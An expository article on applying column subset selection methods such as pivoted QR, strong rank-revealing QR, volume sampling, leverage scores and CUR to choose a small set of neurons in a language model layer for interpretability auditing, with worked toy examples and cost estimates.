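# Column subset selection for choosing which neurons to audit

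## What it would mean for a few neurons to stand in for a layer

Column subset selection is the linear algebra problem of choosing k columns of a matrix so that linear combinations of them approximate the other columns as closely as possible. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called activations. Each position in that list is a neuron. Recording one layer's activations on many inputs gives a matrix with one column per neuron. An auditor inspects a trained model to learn what it represents and what it might do. If linear combinations of a few columns closely approximate the rest, the auditor could perhaps examine only those few neurons.

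Auditing a few neurons in place of a whole layer is appealing because language models have so many neurons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, has 458,752. But "stand in for" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

### A layer as a table

To build the activation matrix, A, we run a model on a sample of texts, called the calibration set, and record every neuron's activation at every token (a word or piece of a word). The matrix has one row per token and one column per neuron. An invented example with five tokens and four neurons is enough to show the ideas.

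| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| three | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| seven | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| arsenic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to cities, neuron 2 to numbers, neuron 3 to both, and neuron 4 to a poison. Column 3 is exactly the sum of columns 1 and 2. The rank of a matrix is the number of columns left after removing, one at a time, any column that is a weighted sum of the other remaining columns, so this matrix has rank 3.

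Rank is a crude measure, because in a real layer small variations make almost every column slightly independent of the rest. Singular values also show how large each independent part is. To find the largest one, we compare all weighted mixes of the four neurons whose squared weights add up to 1, and pick the mix whose values over the five tokens have the largest sum of squares. Here that mix weights neurons 1, 2 and 3 in the ratio 2 : 1 : 3 and leaves out neuron 4. Its sum of squares is 20, so the largest singular value is the square root of 20, about 4.47. Repeating the search among mixes at right angles to those already found gives about 2.45, then 1, then 0. The squares of the singular values (20, 6, 1 and 0) add up to 27, which is also the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table.

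Keeping only the k largest singular values and their mixes gives the closest possible matrix of rank k. Erhard Schmidt proved a version of this in 1907, and Carl Eckart and Gale Young rediscovered it in 1936. The loss is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. In the example, with k = 2, the loss is 1 out of 27, or about 4 percent.

That optimum consists of mixes of neurons, so it doesn't tell us which neurons to look at. *STAT* (2024), which describes a method for shrinking trained language models, gives this as its reason for using an interpolative decomposition instead. The decomposition has the form A ≈ A_J T, where A_J holds the chosen columns and T holds the coefficients that rebuild every column from them. If we choose neurons 1 and 2, T rebuilds neuron 3 as their sum and neuron 4 as zero. The reconstruction error, A − A_J T, then has a total squared size of 1, which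 happens to match the optimum. *STAT* instead measures error in the worst direction, where it is 1 against 4.47 for A, or 22 percent. Neurons 1 and 3 would work equally well, because subtracting column 1 from column 3 recovers column 2, and so would neurons 2 and 3. If we can choose only one neuron, the best choice is neuron 3, with a squared error of 7.15, compared with 7 for the best mix. A layer with thousands of columns has too many subsets to compare them all, so the search needs an algorithm.

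### Where the neurons sit

Current language models are transformers, in which activations can be recorded at more than one place. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the options. At each token the model maintains a vector, the residual stream, that runs through all the layers. Each layer adds to it an attention output, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Inside the MLP, weights and a nonlinear function turn the residual vector into a longer list of hidden activations. A second matrix, the down-projection, then mixes those into the MLP output. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 32 layers has 14,336 hidden activations, while the MLP output and the residual stream each have 4,096 coordinates. "Neuron" here means one of the hidden activations,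 after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection.

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small example. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so its weighted sum is 0.666. ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves this sum unchanged. Another neuron in the same layer has only negative weights, so ReLU sets its output to zero. Llama's neurons are slightly more complicated. Each one computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the results, so its activation can be negative or positive.

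Column subset selection makes sense only where individual columns mean something, so it matters where in the network the activations are taken. Matrices read from the residual stream and write to it. In an idealised model, one could rotate the whole stream, counter-rotate those matrices and get the same outputs, so no set of axes is special. When a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, rotating its input and then undoing the rotation afterwards can change the result. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating the pair 45 degrees counterclockwise, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1). Researchers therefore call the axes on which the nonlinearity acts a privileged basis. Rotating an activation matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, but it can completely change which columns are worth choosing.

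Measurements mostly agree with this. Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour, in this case matching a verb to its subject. Circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and the researchers suggest the privileged basis as the reason. In image models, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many distinct visual concepts lined up with single units of the classifier AlexNet, and found that the count fell as the axes were randomly rotated by larger amounts. In the residual stream, however, a few coordinates are unusually large, although nothing in the architecture explains why. Caples reports in a post on the forum LessWrong that researchers at Anthropic ruled out several causes and, by elimination, attributed the effect to the Adam optimizer,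 the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training. The residual axes of trained models are therefore not wholly arbitrary, but the case for treating them as units is much weaker than it is for hidden activations.

### Features and neurons

A privileged basis makes a model's concepts more likely to align with individual neurons, but does not guarantee it. In interpretability research, a "feature" is a property of the input that the model represents, usually modeled as a direction in activation space. In an MLP layer, such a direction is a linear combination of neurons, and *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) searches for features in this form.

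In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that are not orthogonal. One symptom is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated features, as neuron 3 does in the table. Real models have both polysemantic neurons and neurons that respond to a single feature. According to Feucht and Bau's summary, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Wes Gurnee and coauthors, 2023) reports middle-layer neurons specific to one property, such as whether the text is Python code, and early-layer neurons that each respond to a number of rare phrases.

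A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to approximate activations as sparse combinations of a large set of learned directions, in the hope that each direction is one feature. The approximation is imperfect, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) has to include an explicit error term to keep the model's outputs unchanged. A transcoder is a sparse learned replacement for an MLP layer that predicts the layer's output from its input. Both give the auditor new units to read, whereas column subset selection keeps the model's original neurons and tries to reduce how many the auditor has to read.

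### What it costs to audit a neuron

Describing a neuron usually starts with the text on which it is most active. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, automated this for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their corpus combined a million chat conversations with a 10-billion-token sample of web text. For each neuron, they collected the excerpts with the highest activations and, separately, those with the lowest. A language model read 10 to 20 of these excerpts and proposed descriptions of what they had in common. A second model, the simulator, used a description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some fresh excerpts. Each description's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations over 20 strongly activating excerpts and 5 random ones.

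Getting a good description depends heavily on scoring the candidates. For one neuron in the last layer, a candidate description about "official documentation" scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. On a sample of 100 neurons, the best automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and those of a human expert averaged 0.55. However, the scores are based mostly on the strongest activations, and Choi and colleagues sometimes saw behaviour that depended on weaker ones. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content.

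A neuron's description covers when the neuron is active, but not how the model uses that activation. To test this use, researchers ablate the neuron, which means fixing its activation at zero or at its average over a dataset, and run the model again. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment on a scene classifier in which removing a single "snow" unit cut accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 percent.

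Describing neurons automatically has become cheap. Choi and colleagues paid $15,951 to generate descriptions for all 458,752 neurons in Llama and $5,174 for the simulations, about $21,000 in total or $0.046 per neuron. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* had already covered all 307,200 neurons of the much older GPT-2, although only a little over 1,000 of those explanations scored 0.8 or more. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later estimated that describing 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. An auditor who wants only automatic descriptions therefore has little reason to select a subset of neurons. Describing only 5 percent of Llama's neurons would save about $20,000, which is small compared with the risk of skipping a neuron that matters.

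Human review and causal tests are harder to extend to every neuron. The expert in the Transluce comparison needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace the whole model would take some 27,500 hours, roughly 14 years of full-time work, while 5 percent of it would take under 1,400 hours. At one minute per ablation, testing every neuron separately would occupy one machine for more than ten months, and there are over 100 billion pairs. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) looked for sets of neurons that carry gender bias. A greedy search, which adds neurons one at a time and retests the whole set, required too much computation, so the study ranked neurons by their individual effects. Researchers already audit subsets when their tools are expensive to run. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) applied MAIA, an AI agent that investigates neurons in image models, to 100 neurons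 drawn at random from layers of 2,048 and 3,072 neurons. A more sophisticated selection method therefore has to do better than random sampling.

### Three claims in one phrase

The weakest claim is that the chosen columns rebuild the others, meaning that A − A_J T is small. This claim is only about a table of numbers, and anyone with the calibration set can check it. Testing it can reveal redundancy that comparing neurons in pairs misses. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) grouped neurons whose activations correlate strongly. In the invented table, neuron 3 has a correlation of only 0.61 with neuron 1 and 0.25 with neuron 2, so such a method could easily keep all three, even though neurons 1 and 2 together determine neuron 3 exactly.

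A stronger claim is that the chosen neurons preserve the model's behaviour. The two claims are connected because the next step in the MLP is linear. If W is the down-projection, the layer's output is AW, and swapping in the rebuilt activations changes it by (A − A_J T)W. A perfect rebuild therefore leaves the output unchanged, at least on the calibration set. An imperfect rebuild may change the output more or less than the size of its error suggests. Llama's down-projection takes 14,336 numbers to 4,096, so there are at least 10,240 independent directions in which an error has no effect on the output. The down-projection can also amplify errors. Suppose the layer in the table has a single output, with a weight of 10 on neuron 4 and 1 on each of the others. Keeping neurons 1 and 2 still loses only 4 percent of the squared activations, but it loses two thirds of the squared output.

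The test for behaviour also has to match the claim. Arora and colleagues measure a circuit's faithfulness by fixing every neuron outside it at its average and measuring how much of the model's performance remains, on a scale where 0 corresponds to ablating everything and 1 to the intact model. If the circuit is neurons 1 and 2, this test fixes neuron 3 at its average of 1.4 even though the pair predicts it perfectly, so a subset that can reconstruct the layer can still fail as a circuit.

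Activation statistics can be badly misleading about a model's behaviour. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of ranking neurons in language models. On Llama-3.1-8B, ranking by mean activation gave nearly the same order with 8 calibration samples as with 128, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But zeroing the 30 percent ranked lowest raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to about 140,000. Perplexity rose only to 66 with a ranking that combined two attribution methods, which estimate each unit's influence on the output. This shows that a stable selection can still be a bad one. It is not direct evidence against column subset selection, because the units included rows of the attention weights as well as of the MLP, and mean activation scores each unit alone without trying to reconstruct anything.

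Third, and most important to an auditor, reading the chosen neurons should reveal what the layer represents. Low reconstruction error gives little assurance of this, even in the table. Neurons 1 and 2 are easy to interpret because one responds to cities and the other to numbers. Neurons 1 and 3 reconstruct the table equally well, but they respond to "cities" and "cities or numbers", so the auditor has to subtract one from the other to isolate numbers. If the auditor can read only one neuron, the criterion picks neuron 3, which is polysemantic. The criterion also drops the neuron that responds to arsenic first, perhaps the one a safety auditor would most like to find, because it is rarely active and contributes little to the total.

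No published audit appears to have chosen its neurons by column subset selection. The seven rankings that Eswar and colleagues tested use attribution, activation, weight magnitude or chance. The closest work is in verification, which tries to prove properties of networks. In *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) look for a subset of neurons that can represent a whole layer, treat the search as a variant of column subset selection, and replace the remaining neurons with linear combinations of the chosen ones. They want a smaller network that is easier to verify, while *STAT* is meant to produce one that takes less computation to run, and neither goal requires anyone to examine individual neurons.

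## How the columns are chosen

Looking for exact dependence finds almost no redundant neurons in a real layer. This method keeps the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others, and drops the rest. *Diversity Networks* (Mariet and Sra, 2015), a paper about shrinking trained networks, explains why it removes so little. Each column has one entry per input, and a dataset can easily have far more inputs than the layer has neurons. The columns are then very likely to be independent, so the largest independent set is the whole layer.

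In Llama, this independence comes from the nonlinearity. Every neuron starts from weighted sums of the same 4,096 inputs, so a table of 14,336 such sums has rank 4,096 at most. Applying the smooth function and multiplying the results are nonlinear steps, which can raise the rank to as much as 14,336.

If the calibration set is too small, the reconstruction error can be misleadingly low. With 1,000 tokens, the activation matrix has rank at most 1,000, so some set of 1,000 neurons reconstructs the other 13,336 perfectly on those tokens, regardless of what the neurons compute. A low error is informative only if there are many more tokens than chosen neurons, and it is more convincing when measured on tokens that weren't used to choose them.

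It is therefore useful to measure how nearly the columns depend on each other. One measure is the numerical rank, which *What Is a Rank-Revealing Factorization?* (2021) defines as the smallest rank that can be reached by changing the matrix by at most ε in any direction. This equals the number of singular values larger than ε. It is stable only if there is a clear gap between the singular values just above and just below ε. If the singular values shrink gradually, a slightly different ε gives a different rank, and the number of neurons to keep depends on how much the auditor is willing to read.

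### The quantity to minimise

We want the set J of k neurons and the coefficients T that minimise the squared reconstruction error,

‖A − A_J T‖².

Once J is fixed, T is easy to find by regressing each column on the chosen columns with ordinary least squares. This gives T = A_J⁺A, where the pseudoinverse A_J⁺ performs the regression. Choosing J is harder. For 5 percent of a Llama layer, or 717 neurons, the number of possible sets has more than 1,200 digits. Cortinovis and Kressner (2024) note in *Adaptive randomized pivoting for column subset selection, DEIM, and low-rank approximation* that finding the best set is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case, so practical methods look for a good set instead.

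A variant approximates the next layer's input, AW, where W holds the outgoing weights, by giving the chosen neurons new weights W̃ that minimise ‖AW − A_J W̃‖². Mariet and Sra refit their networks this way. For a fixed J the solution is W̃ = TW, with the same T as before, so each kept neuron takes over part of the outgoing weights of the neurons it helps to rebuild. But the two objectives can lead to different choices of J, as a small example with three tokens and four neurons shows.

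| Token | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron n3 is the sum of n1 and n2, and n4 is active only on the third token. Suppose the next layer has a single unit that adds up the four neurons with weight 1. Its input on the three tokens is 8, 6 and 1, which is exactly 2 × n3 + n4. The pair {n3, n4} therefore reconstructs this input perfectly, while {n1, n2} gets the third token wrong. But {n1, n2} is better at reconstructing the four neurons' activations, whose squares add up to 51. Its squared error is 1, compared with 11.52 for {n3, n4}.

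Mariet and Sra use the outgoing weights only for refitting, and choose the neurons from their activations alone. The methods below do the same.

### Taking the largest leftover

The standard method is QR with column pivoting, or pivoted QR. Businger and Golub (1965) published it as a computer program for least-squares problems in *Linear Least Squares Solutions by Householder Transformations*. The method first takes the column with the largest sum of squares. It then subtracts from every other column the multiple of the chosen column that fits best, leaving only the part at right angles to the chosen column. It takes the column with the largest leftover, subtracts again, and continues until it has k columns or every leftover is smaller than some tolerance. After each step, Businger and Golub update each column's sum of squares by subtracting the square of the component just removed, instead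 of recomputing the sum.

In the example, the sums of squares are 16, 9, 25 and 1, so pivoted QR first picks n3, the neuron that mixes n1 and n2. Subtracting 0.64 × n3 from n1 leaves (1.44, −1.92, 0), and subtracting 0.36 × n3 from n2 leaves (−1.44, 1.92, 0). Both remainders have a squared length of 5.76, and n4's is still 1. The squared error with one neuron is therefore 12.52, compared with about 12.11 for the best weighted mix of neurons.

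At the second step, n1 and n2 tie. Choosing either one reduces the other's leftover to zero, because any two of n1, n2 and n3 determine the third. The error falls to 1 out of 51, the lowest possible for a rank-2 approximation. The pair {n1, n2} has the same error and is easier to interpret, since each neuron responds to a single token. Pivoted QR cannot return that pair, because it selects n3 first and never removes a column. It also doesn't select n4 until k = 3, although no other neuron can rebuild any part of n4.

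The method never removes a column it has chosen, so the set for k = 100 contains the set for k = 99. The auditor therefore gets a ranked list of neurons and can stop anywhere in it. The leftovers also show how badly each unchosen neuron is rebuilt, and an auditor could compare the length of each leftover with the neuron's original length. At k = 2, this comparison would show that none of n4 is rebuilt, even though the overall error is 2 percent.

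The method is sensitive to scale, and a neuron's scale is partly arbitrary. If we multiply n4's activations by 6 and divide its outgoing weights by 6, the layer's output stays the same, but n4 now has length 6 and pivoted QR picks it first. Each neuron in a Llama layer has two weighted sums, and anyone could make this change by rescaling the one that does not pass through the smooth function. The rescaled example also shows that pivoted QR does not always pick the column that reduces the error most. Picking n4 first leaves a squared error of 50, while picking n3 first would leave 47.52, because n3 also accounts for much of n1 and n2.

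Scaling every column to length 1 before selection removes this arbitrariness. In the example, {n3, n4} then has an error of 1 out of a total of 4, the same as {n1, n2}, so a rarely active neuron is no longer at a disadvantage. But scaling also amplifies neurons whose small activations are mostly noise.

### Swapping columns

A method that never removes a column it has chosen can be stuck with a poor early choice. *Efficient Algorithms for Computing a Strong Rank-Revealing QR Factorization* (Gu and Eisenstat, 1996) illustrates this with a matrix due to Kahan. On that matrix, pivoted QR keeps the columns in their original order and chooses a set that is much closer to being linearly dependent than necessary. The paper's remedy, strong rank-revealing QR, swaps chosen columns for unchosen ones.

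Gu and Eisenstat use volume to decide which swaps are worthwhile. Two columns span a parallelogram, three span a slanted box, and so on. The volume is small if the columns are short or nearly dependent. Adding a column to a set multiplies the volume by that column's leftover length, so pivoted QR always takes the column that gives the largest volume. *Revisiting Column Subset Selection Through the Lens of Submodularity* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2026) uses this fact to analyse pivoted QR as a greedy search for large volume and Gu and Eisenstat's method as a search by single swaps.

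The swapping method starts from k independent columns, usually those from pivoted QR. For each chosen column i and unchosen column j, it computes how many times larger the volume would be after exchanging them:

gain = √(T_ij² + (r_j / d_i)²).

Here T_ij is the coefficient of column i in the rebuilt version of column j, r_j is the leftover length of column j, and d_i is the length of the part of column i at right angles to the other chosen columns. As long as some swap has a gain above a threshold f, the method makes that swap and updates these quantities.

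Under the formula, swapping neuron i for neuron j can be worthwhile either because T_ij is large, meaning that rebuilding neuron j takes a large multiple of neuron i, or because neuron j has more unexplained activity than neuron i contributes on its own. In the example, suppose we start with {n1, n4}, which has volume 4. Neuron n2 has a leftover of 3, n4 contributes a length of 1, and n4 plays no part in rebuilding n2. Replacing n4 with n2 therefore multiplies the volume by 3, giving {n1, n2} a volume of 12.

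However, no swap improves on the pivoted QR choice {n3, n1}, because its volume is 5 × 2.4 = 12 and {n1, n2} and {n2, n3} also have volume 12. Swapping can repair a nearly dependent set, but it gives no basis for choosing the readable pair over the mixed ones.

With f = 1, the search might take exponentially long. A larger threshold prevents this, because every swap multiplies the volume by more than f and the volume has a maximum. Ipsen and Saibaba quote a limit of k log_f √n swaps, where n is the number of neurons. For 717 neurons out of 14,336 and f = 2, that is just under 5,000. When the search ends, no coefficient in T exceeds f in absolute value. This helps with interpreting T, because no neuron can be rebuilt as the small difference between huge multiples of other neurons.

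Volume is only a proxy for reconstruction error, so the set with the largest volume may not have the smallest error. Once we scale the example's columns to length 1, {n1, n4} has volume 1 and error 1.36, while {n1, n3} has volume 0.6 and error 1. *A Statistical View of Column Subset Selection* (2023) describes a search that swaps columns to improve the selection objective directly. It removes each chosen column in turn, fills its place with the column that scores best on that objective, and stops when a full pass changes nothing. The search needs only the neurons' covariance matrix, not the original table of activations.

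### Drawing columns at random

Random selection can have better guarantees than pivoted QR, and it sometimes includes neurons that a deterministic rule would never select. Volume sampling draws a set of k columns with probability proportional to the square of its volume. In the example, each of the three pairs from n1, n2 and n3 has a squared volume of 144. The pairs {n3, n4}, {n1, n4} and {n2, n4} have squared volumes of 25, 16 and 9. The total is 482, so about 90 percent of draws select one of the three pairs with the lowest error, and about 10 percent include n4.

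A real layer has too many sets to list. *Efficient volume sampling for row/column subset selection* (Deshpande and Rademacher, 2010) gives an algorithm that draws one column at a time instead. It works because the sum of all the squared volumes depends only on the singular values. In the example, the squared singular values are about 38.89, 11.11 and 1. Multiplying them in pairs and adding the three products gives 482, without computing the volume for any pair of neurons. The algorithm uses such sums to calculate the exact probability that each column comes first. It draws one, removes that column's direction from all the others, and repeats until it has k columns.

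Volume sampling is a special case of a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random sets in which similar items tend not to appear together. The process uses a table L of similarities between neurons, and the probability of drawing a set is proportional to the determinant of the rows and columns of L for the neurons in that set. For two neurons that each have similarity 1 to themselves and s to each other, the determinant is 1 − s², which is close to 0 for near-duplicates, so they are rarely drawn together. If L contains the inner products of the columns, the determinant equals the squared volume.

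Mariet and Sra draw neurons this way but measure similarity by exp(−β × squared distance), where the distance is between two neurons' columns of activations. This gave much better results than inner products in their experiments, which tested how well pruned networks performed. But distance is a poor guide to whether one neuron's activations can be reconstructed from another's. If one neuron's activations are always exactly twice another's, each column can be reconstructed perfectly from the other, yet the distance between them may be large. Mariet and Sra acknowledge that their samples can contain linearly dependent neurons.

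The choice of β also matters. The paper sets it to 10 divided by the number of inputs, and its hidden neurons have activations between 0 and 1. In the four-neuron example, this rule makes every similarity smaller than one in a trillion, so all six pairs are almost equally likely to be chosen. Llama's activations also have no fixed range, so anyone applying the method there would have to choose a new β.

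### Leverage scores

Leverage scores measure how much each neuron contributes to the main directions of the activation matrix. The right singular vectors for the r largest singular values form the columns of a matrix V, which has one row per neuron. A neuron's leverage score is the sum of the squared entries in its row. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to r.

In the example with r = 2, n1, n2 and n3 each score 2/3, and n4 scores 0. The scores don't reflect the differences in length between the first three, because V records which directions the neurons span and not how strongly they are active. The simplest method draws neurons independently with probabilities proportional to these scores. It has to draw more than r neurons, partly because it can draw the same one twice. In the example, two draws pick the same neuron a third of the time.

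Cortinovis and Kressner remove this problem by updating the scores after each draw. They project the chosen neuron's row out of V, which reduces its score to zero and lowers the scores of neurons that duplicate it. The set is complete after r draws. In the example, this gives {n1, n2}, {n1, n3} or {n2, n3} with equal probability and never n4. The procedure is equivalent to a determinantal point process with VVᵀ as its similarity table, and it chooses the set from V alone. Osinsky's related deterministic method does use the activations, and at each step takes the column that increases the error least.

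The discrete empirical interpolation method (DEIM), which engineers use to speed up physical simulations, also works from V but uses no randomness. It goes through the mixes in V one at a time. From the first mix, it chooses the neuron with the largest weight, ignoring signs. It then subtracts a multiple of the first mix from the second so that the chosen neuron's weight becomes zero, and chooses the neuron with the largest remaining weight. It corrects each later mix in the same way, so that the weights on all the neurons already chosen are zero. In the example, the first mix is (0.56, 0.24, 0.80, 0), so DEIM chooses n3. The second is (0.60, −0.78, −0.18, 0), which the correction turns into (0.73, −0.73, 0, 0), a tie between n1 and n2. Pivoted QR gives the same result.

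Every method based on V depends on where one cuts off the singular values. Raising r from 2 to 3 moves n4's leverage score from 0, which makes it impossible to draw, to 1, the highest possible. Ridge leverage scores replace this cutoff with a gradual one. If a_j is the column of neuron j and I is the identity matrix, its score is

a_jᵀ(AAᵀ + λI)⁻¹a_j,

where a larger λ discounts weak directions more heavily. With λ = 10, the four neurons score 0.43, 0.37, 0.52 and 0.09. A common choice for λ is the smallest possible squared error with k dimensions, divided by k. For k = 2 this is 0.5, and the scores become 0.65, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.67. The neuron that ordinary leverage scores excluded is now marginally the most likely to be drawn. For an auditor concerned about rare behaviour this is a real advantage, although ridge sampling normally draws more than k neurons and the result depends heavily on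 λ.

### Rebuilding the other neurons

Once the set is fixed, T follows almost for free from pivoted QR. The factorization writes the reordered columns as the product of Q, whose columns are at right angles and have length 1, and R, which has zeros below its diagonal. R splits into blocks:

R = [ R₁₁ R₁₂ ; 0 R₂₂ ].

R₁₁ describes the chosen columns, R₁₂ the part of the other columns that lies in the span of the chosen ones, and R₂₂ the remainder. The coefficients for the unchosen neurons are R₁₁⁻¹R₁₂, and each chosen neuron has coefficient 1 on itself. These coefficients form T, which completes the interpolative decomposition.

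For the pair {n3, n1}, R₁₁ has 5 and 3.2 in its first row and 0 and 2.4 in its second. The column of R₁₂ for n2 is (1.8, −2.4). In the bottom row, 2.4 times the coefficient of n1 must equal −2.4, so that coefficient is −1. The top row then gives a coefficient of 1 for n3, which recovers n2 = n3 − n1. Both coefficients for n4 are 0, and its leftover of 1 is in R₂₂.

T has one row per chosen neuron and one column per neuron in the layer, so for 717 chosen neurons in a Llama layer it holds about 10 million coefficients. A CUR decomposition, A ≈ CUR, replaces T with the product UR, which is easier to inspect. C contains the chosen columns, R now stands for the chosen rows (tokens, in an activation matrix), and U is a small matrix that links them. For given C and R, U = C⁺AR⁺ minimises the squared error. With neurons n1 and n2 and tokens 1 and 2, U has 1/4 and 1/3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere,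 and CUR reproduces every column of A except n4.

*A Geometric View of Adaptive Cross Approximation via Exterior Algebra* (Loe, Huang and Needell, 2026) studies a version that needs less computation, in which U is the inverse of the block where the chosen rows and columns cross. In the example, that block has 4 and 3 on its diagonal, so U is the same. The usual method for building this version finds the largest entry in the remaining error and takes its row and column together. Here the first such entry is the 4 on token 1, which n1 and n3 share. If ties go to the lower-numbered neuron, the method ends with {n1, n2}, the readable pair, but this depends on an arbitrary tie-break, and the opposite one would make it start with n3.

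Loe and colleagues point out that real rows and columns can preserve properties that singular vectors obscure, such as sparsity and the absence of negative values. This helps with reading activations, since a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative and is often zero. The coefficients need not share these properties. For example, n1 has a negative coefficient in n2 = n3 − n1. In other fields, CUR is attractive mainly because it can work from a few rows and columns when the full matrix would take too much computation to produce. That matters less here because running the model on a token produces the activations of the whole layer.

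### What selection costs

Suppose the calibration set has m = 100,000 tokens and we want k = 717 of the n = 14,336 neurons in one Llama layer. The table gives the leading terms of each method's running time, without constant factors. The terms for strong rank-revealing QR come from the worst-case running time in *A sublinear-time randomized algorithm for column and row subset selection* (2024), with f = 2. Those for volume sampling are for the faster algorithm in *Optimal Column-Based Low-Rank Matrix Reconstruction* (2011), after an ordinary QR factorization reduces the activation matrix to n rows.

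| Method | Leading terms | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pivoted QR | mnk | 1 trillion |
| Strong rank-revealing QR | mnk log₂ n | 14 trillion |
| Determinantal sampling (Mariet and Sra) | mn² + n³ | 24 trillion |
| Computing all singular vectors | mn² | 21 trillion |
| Adaptive leverage sampling or DEIM, given those vectors | nk² | 7 billion |
| Exact volume sampling | mn² + kn³ | 2,100 trillion |

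Including constants, Gu and Eisenstat's operation count for pivoted QR comes to about 4 trillion per layer, or about 130 trillion for all 32 layers. Obtaining the activations takes much more computation, roughly 1,600 trillion operations to pass 100,000 tokens through a model with 8 billion weights. The amount of computation is therefore not a strong reason to prefer one selection method over another, except for exact volume sampling. Gu and Eisenstat report that their swapping algorithm is nearly as fast as pivoted QR on most problems. Pivoted QR is also the easiest to obtain because it is built into MATLAB's qr function, as *Optimal Sensor Placement in Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection* (2026) mentions.

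Memory is a tighter limit. The activation matrix in this example has 1.4 billion entries and takes 5.7 gigabytes at four bytes each, and it grows with every token. The table of inner products AᵀA has about 206 million entries however many tokens there are, and a program can build it token by token without storing the activations. Ipsen and Saibaba prove that a related method, pivoted Cholesky factorization, picks the same columns from AᵀA as pivoted QR picks from A, apart from ties. But squaring the data makes rounding errors worse, so the weakest directions become unreliable.

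Operation counts also understate how long pivoting takes, because moving columns around prevents a computer from using its fastest matrix routines. Grigori and Xue (2025) address this in *Randomized strong rank-revealing QR for column subset selection and low-rank matrix approximation* by choosing the columns from a sketch. They multiply A by a random matrix to replace its many rows with far fewer random mixtures of them. The sketch keeps one column per neuron and approximately preserves lengths and angles. They run the swapping algorithm on the sketch, then factorize the full matrix in the resulting order without further pivoting. If 2,000 mixtures were enough for the Llama layer, the search would handle one fiftieth of the data.

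## What the theorems guarantee about the chosen columns

Most theorems about column subset selection compare the chosen columns with the best approximation of the same rank. Any matrix built from k columns has rank at most k, so no k neurons can have a smaller squared error than the best k weighted mixes of neurons. That minimum is the sum of the squares of all the singular values after the k-th:

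τₖ = σₖ₊₁² + … + σₙ².

The minimum error in the worst direction (the spectral norm) is σₖ₊₁. In the example with three tokens and neurons n1 to n4, the squared singular values are about 38.89, 11.11, 1 and 0, so τ₁ is 12.11 and τ₂ is 1. A typical theorem states that some set of k columns, or the set that a particular algorithm finds, has an error of at most a given factor times the minimum.

### A factor of k + 1

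Deshpande, Rademacher and colleagues (2006), in *Matrix Approximation and Projective Clustering via Volume Sampling*, prove that there is always a set of k columns with a squared error of at most (k + 1)τₖ. They show that volume sampling meets this bound on average, so at least one set must meet it.

To compute the average, we multiply each set's error by its squared volume, add up the results, and divide by the total squared volume of all the sets. The error of a set is the sum of the squared leftovers of the neurons outside it. Multiplying a set's squared volume by the squared leftover of neuron j gives the squared volume of the set with j added. The sum therefore contains only squared volumes of sets of k + 1 neurons, and each of these appears k + 1 times, once for every member that could have been the one added. Sums of squared volumes depend only on the singular values, so

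average error = (k + 1) eₖ₊₁ / eₖ,

where eₖ is the sum of all products of k different squared singular values. Any product of k + 1 of them must include one from beyond the k-th place. Taking out the smallest leaves a product of k, which shows that eₖ₊₁ is at most eₖ × τₖ, and the bound follows.

In the four-neuron example with k = 2, e₃ is 432 and e₂ is 482, so the average error is 3 × 432 / 482, or 2.69. The bound is 3, and the best pairs have an error of 1.

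No theorem that covers every matrix can improve on the factor k + 1. Deshpande and colleagues construct k + 1 columns for which every choice of k has a squared error almost k + 1 times the best possible. For k = 1, their construction amounts to two neurons with activations (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01) on two tokens. The best mix of the two reproduces the first token perfectly and gives 0 on the second, for a squared error of 0.0002. If we keep only neuron 1, we have to rebuild neuron 2 as roughly −1 times neuron 1. This gives −0.01 on the second token instead of 0.01, for a squared error of about 0.0004. With more neurons, the missing one is roughly minus the sum of all the others, so k small discrepancies add up.

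Deshpande and Rademacher use the averaging argument to build a deterministic algorithm. At each step, it computes the average error that would result from adding each candidate neuron and choosing the rest by volume sampling, then adds the candidate with the lowest average. This average never rises from one step to the next, so the final set meets the bound.

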